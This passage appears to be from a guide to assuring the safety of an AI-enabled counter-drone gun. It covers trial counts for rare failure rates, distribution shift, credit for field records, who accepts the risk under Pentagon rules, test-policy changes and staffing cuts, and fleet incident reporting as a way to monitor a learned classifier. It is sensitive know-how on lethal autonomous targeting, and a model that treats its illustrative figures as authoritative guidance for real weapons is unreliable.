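By the rule above, the team would need about 440 million trials without a failure (3 × 146,000 ÷ 0.001), which would take one base about 30,000 years to collect. Each trial would also have to involve the whole gun, including the guard and the operator.

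The team can get much further by testing the parts of the claim separately. In automatic mode, a mishap needs both a wrong label and a miss by the corridor guard. Suppose the team allows automatic fire only in clear air. It replays the 57,600 clear-air recordings with the label forced to "drone", and the guard blocks every shot. This supports a miss rate below 3 ÷ 57,600, or 1 in 19,200. Combining the two limits gives:

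1/4,900 × 1/19,200 = about 1 in 94 million

Over the 140,160 clear-air tracks in ten years, the probability of a mishap would be about 1.5 in 1,000, which is close to the target. This estimate uses recordings the team already has.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the guard is no more likely to miss a mislabelled track than any other. In the earlier example, dust made the guard 20 times as likely to miss the tracks that the classifier had mislabelled. If some unknown condition in clear air had the same effect, the probability would rise from 1.5 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. Confidence in the combined figure is also below 95%, because either of the two limits could be wrong.

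### Conditions the tests leave out

All of these figures describe the mix of tracks in the tests. An allowance of 7 in a billion leaves almost no room for anything unfamiliar. Imagine that 1 friendly track in 100,000 is of a kind no test included, such as a damaged helicopter trailing smoke, and that the gun fires at 1 in 1,000 of these. They would add:

1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 in a billion

This exceeds the whole allowance, even though the base would see such a track only once or twice in ten years. Distribution shift can therefore invalidate the claim through events too rare for anyone at the base to notice a pattern. An enemy may also create new conditions after the tests because the old ones no longer work.

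Stratified testing, in which the team sets the number of tracks for each condition, makes better use of a limited budget. If the team collected 6,000 new tracks at random, about 240 would be dusty, and finding no errors in those would support an error rate in dust below 1 in 80. If it collected 3,000 of the 6,000 in dust, finding no errors in those would support a rate below 1 in 1,000. The team would still need to know how common dust is at the base to calculate a yearly figure.

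Simulation is much better at finding failures than at showing that there are none. It can supply situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a helicopter crossing behind a drone at the moment of firing. The acting head of the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible", and that testers must keep comparing simulated predictions with physical tests. The team could simulate 440 million tracks, but that would measure the failure rate of the simulated gun, not the real one. To confirm that the simulator gets a failure rate of 7 in a billion right, the team would need about as many real tracks as before.

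Evidence from earlier versions can help, though the team has to decide how much it counts. Suppose ten bases have used an older version of the gun for two years, over 292,000 friendly tracks, without firing at any of them. The new version then passes a test of 20,000 tracks:

| Credit for the old record | Equivalent trials | Supported rate of shots at friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | Below 1 in 6,700 |
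| One-tenth | 49,200 | Below 1 in 16,400 |
| Full | 312,000 | Below 1 in 104,000 |

The range is wide, and no formula gives the right credit. Full credit would be hard to defend if the engineers had retrained the classifier, because the new version could fail on tracks that the old one handled. The engineers should agree on the credit with an independent reviewer before the test.

### Who accepts the risk

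MIL-STD-882E names no officials. According to its scope statement, which GlobalSpec reproduces, the Pentagon's 5000 series of acquisition instructions defines them. The instruction of January 2015 assigned the decision by risk level:

| Risk | Official who accepts it | Must a user representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, who heads acquisition for the service | Yes |
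| Serious | Program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium or Low | Programme manager | No |

The Pentagon has since introduced portfolio acquisition executives, so a programme should check who now has the middle role.

A risk acceptance covers one configuration of the system, used in a stated way and environment, so the same hazard may need several acceptances. The gun might need one before a firing trial with soldiers nearby and another before it goes to a base with helicopters.

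This arrangement gives programmes a reason to lower their estimates. Moving a risk from Serious to Medium transfers the decision from a more senior official to the programme manager, who also has to meet the schedule. For a Catastrophic mishap, the move requires a probability of less than one in a million. No realistic test of the gun could support that figure, so an official who sees it should ask which design feature justifies it. A mechanical stop that keeps the barrel too low to aim at aircraft might justify it.

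The official also needs more than a summary figure. "The classifier is 99.95% accurate" is true of the first test, and it omits dust, snow, the guard and the size of the test. A more useful statement for the gun would be:

> The gun may shoot down a friendly helicopter and kill its crew. With automatic fire limited to clear air, tests support a probability of up to 1.5 in 1,000 over ten years if the guard and the classifier fail independently. If they share a cause of failure, the probability could be 3 in 100. We have no data for snow. This estimate applies to version 4 of the classifier, the current camera and this base.

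Both figures are above one in a thousand, so the team would have to report the risk as High and take it to the component acquisition executive. The executive should also see the alternatives and their disadvantages, including how many more drones would probably get through if an operator had to approve every shot. Without that comparison, the executive could refuse to accept the risk and leave the soldiers in the barracks less safe.

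### US test policy for learned components

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, governs operational tests (realistic trials of the whole system) and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, which includes the gun's classifier. It does not yet apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because the Pentagon considers the test procedures for them immature. If a weapon learned its manoeuvres by trial and error, the manual would therefore not cover that learned behaviour, which is the hardest part of the weapon to analyse.

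The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers use the first to train the model and the second to adjust its settings. They share the third with the testers, so that both measure performance in the same way. The fourth is the independent test set, which shares no items with the others and is never seen by developers. It has to represent operations and include examples unlike the training data, which for the gun would mean examples with snow.

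Several other provisions match weaknesses identified in the earlier analyses. Test plans must include a strategy for evaluating the safety of critical AI functions. Testers must evaluate the consequences of errors and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They must also examine the model inside the complete system and consider whether compressing the model to fit the hardware has changed its performance. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's specifications, which is much easier if the contract secured that access from the start.

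The manual sets no minimum number of trials and no acceptable error rate, so two test teams could follow it and produce very different evidence. It also allows the independent set to consist of real data, synthetic data or both. A team could therefore test the gun entirely on artificial dust, so the official should ask how many of the tracks were real.

The Department of Defense published two guidebooks on testing during development in 2025, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. The first recommends testing early how well users' trust matches the system's performance, partly to avoid costly rework. The second covers the difficulties of removing people from a system or greatly reducing their role.

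All of this policy may change. DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals with its partners. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had separately made 13 recommendations for revising weapon test policy, such as involving testers in acquisition strategies. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. A programme should check for a newer version before it writes the 2024 manual into a contract.

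#### Fewer people to apply it

The test office also has far fewer staff than when it wrote the manual. After the defence secretary ordered cuts in May 2025, its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to the GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). A letter from lawmakers published by Senator Warren's office (2026) gives a starting figure of 126. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025.

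The GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that because of the cuts, weapons were reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. The GAO also asked whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure that DOT&E oversees programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route. The gun might well take that route, since drones are an urgent threat, so its team should not assume that DOT&E will notice a missing test.

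Old results have also become harder to find. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The Pentagon called this a security measure, but the files were still on the same website in mid-August. A team compiling a preliminary hazard list would search these reports, among other records, and POGO has published copies.

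### What should reopen the analysis

A change can invalidate the accepted risk without causing a visible fault, so the team should decide in advance which changes reopen the analysis. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires programme managers to set their own criteria for renewed testing after fielding. The list below suggests which changes should reopen the analysis for the gun.

| Change | What remains valid | What the team has to redo |
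|---|---|---|
| Retraining for the same task | List of functions, severity, control diagram | Tests for each condition, on tracks the developers have not seen; comparison of scores with accuracy; replay of the new errors through the guard |
| New camera or radar | Severity and most commands | Everything for retraining, with recordings from the new sensor; FMEA of the sensor; search for causes of failure shared with the guard |
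| New theatre | Analysis of the software's code | Operating domain, hazard list, severity and STPA scenarios; error rates for the local conditions |
| Approval mode replaced by automatic fire | Classifier's error rates | Control category, criticality index and the tasks it requires; STPA; check on whether senior officials must review the weapon |
| More errors in service than assumed | Whatever the cause does not affect | Search for the cause; FMEA rates; STPA scenarios if the cause is new |

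In every row, the team also has to recalculate the risk and ask for a new acceptance if the old one doesn't cover the change. Most of the work for retraining is repetitive, and computers can do much of it if the recordings exist. Moving to a new theatre takes the most work, even if the gun stays the same. The classifier may meet unfamiliar aircraft, and there may be a village under the line of fire, whereas the village at the old base was behind it.

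A small change to conventional software can also require retesting. If the airspace office starts publishing its corridors in a different map format, the team has to test the guard again, but not the classifier.

#### How many field errors are too many

The last row of the table needs a number. In clear air the team assumed about 1.5 wrong labels a year. Random variation alone would sometimes produce three, so a limit of two would cause frequent false alarms. If errors occur independently, the chances over a year are roughly as follows:

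| Limit that reopens the analysis | False alarm, if the rate is as assumed | Detection, if the true rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more wrong labels | 6% | 64% |
| 5 or more wrong labels | 2% | 44% |

Neither limit works well for one gun. With the stricter limit of five, the team would more likely than not miss a tripling of the error rate for a year. A hundred guns would produce about 12 wrong labels a month at the assumed rate and 36 at the tripled rate, so anyone who saw the combined reports would notice within weeks.

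This is the main argument for incident reporting across a fleet. The reports must include wrong labels that did no harm, because a reporting system that collects only mishaps gives no warning until the gun has shot at someone. Crews will not notice every error, but the gun could log each label, and a program could later compare the logs with the flight records of aircraft that landed safely.

Several existing plans partly address this need. Under DoD Manual 5000.101, testers are to document unexpected outcomes in operations and support both timely detection of changes in the data and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. DOT&E wants to build diagnostics into software so that engineers can find deficiencies early. The GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository of digital test data, since it now relies on one that a contractor manages. None of these would help the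 gun much unless someone were required to read the reports and had the power to switch off automatic fire.

A useful report would include the software version, the weather, the label and score, what the guard and operator did, and the recording. It should go to the engineers and to every other base with the same version. Crews also need protection from blame when they report an error they caught, or they will have a good reason to stay silent.

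### What programmes do in practice

The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) examined how the Pentagon applies its guidelines for responsible AI. The Pentagon adopted six tenets in 2021, and a later plan turned them into 64 lines of work. Its chief digital and AI office issues the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026.

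The auditors surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different AI project. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some of the answers:

| Answer | Officials out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks of using the system in an operational environment | 6 |
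| The project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

The survey does not show that 40% of Pentagon AI projects are unsafe. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. Most respondents had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which are non-binding guidance from a memo, and some projects were at an early stage. The answer about monitoring is still worrying, because the staff of a programme without monitoring cannot tell when its error rate has tripled.

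Staffing may be part of the reason. The division responsible for this guidance had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three posts were filled in February 2026, and the GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO recommended that the AI office define how its forum on responsible AI should work and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but a GAO representative confirmed to NPR that it had made neither change by 22 October.

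### The 2026 strategy: speed and review

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth instead prioritised speed in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, is to become an "AI-first" force and treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Officials must eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification. Hegseth created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. He also wants vendors' latest models in service within 30 days of public release.

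The board could presumably waive much of what a safety team relies on, since MIL-STD-882E and DoD Manual 5000.101 are Defense Department documents. It cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires by law before major weapons enter full production.

Delaying an update for a long review can be more dangerous than fielding it quickly. Suppose a base faces ten hostile drones a month, and a new classifier would let through 2% of them instead of 5%. Over a six-month review, the old classifier would let through an average of 60 × 0.03 = 1.8 more drones than the new one, any of which could kill people in the barracks. The gun's estimated risk to helicopters in clear air was 1.5 in 1,000 over ten years. Even if the true risk were 20 times higher, the delay could be more dangerous. An enemy can also change the outline of its drones between reviews, and some evidence about a learned component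 can only come from use.

However, those figures favour speed only if they are right. The team would need a review to check that the new version really misses 2% of drones, and that the engineers did not achieve this by making it more likely to label helicopters as drones. An error in a learned component also reaches every gun that receives the update. DOT&E, which supports the drive for faster fielding, points out that flaws found early are significantly cheaper and easier to fix.

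*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on procurement law, objects that the strategy treats speed and oversight as a zero-sum choice and turns safeguards into exceptions that officials can negotiate away. The GAO similarly describes responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because troops are quicker to use a system they trust. The commentary adds that the Pentagon is losing the acquisition staff who would have to judge when a waiver is safe. It does not document a weapon that failed because of a waiver, but the cuts at DOT&E and the vacancies in the AI office make its concern about staffing credible.

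Matching the depth of review to what has changed would remove some of the conflict. For routine retraining, engineers could run the new classifier alongside the old one, which would still control the gun. In 30 days, one base would collect 1,200 friendly tracks, enough to support an error rate below 1 in 400 if the new version made no mistakes. A hundred bases would collect 120,000, enough to support a rate below 1 in 40,000 under the same condition, and engineers could examine every track on which the two versions disagreed. A base under heavy attack could adopt the new version sooner if an operator approved each shot and an official accepted the risk for a fixed period.

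The team cannot take this shortcut for a new camera or a first winter in snow, because the recordings it needs do not exist yet. The base can still receive the gun on time if automatic fire stays off in those cases until the recordings exist.
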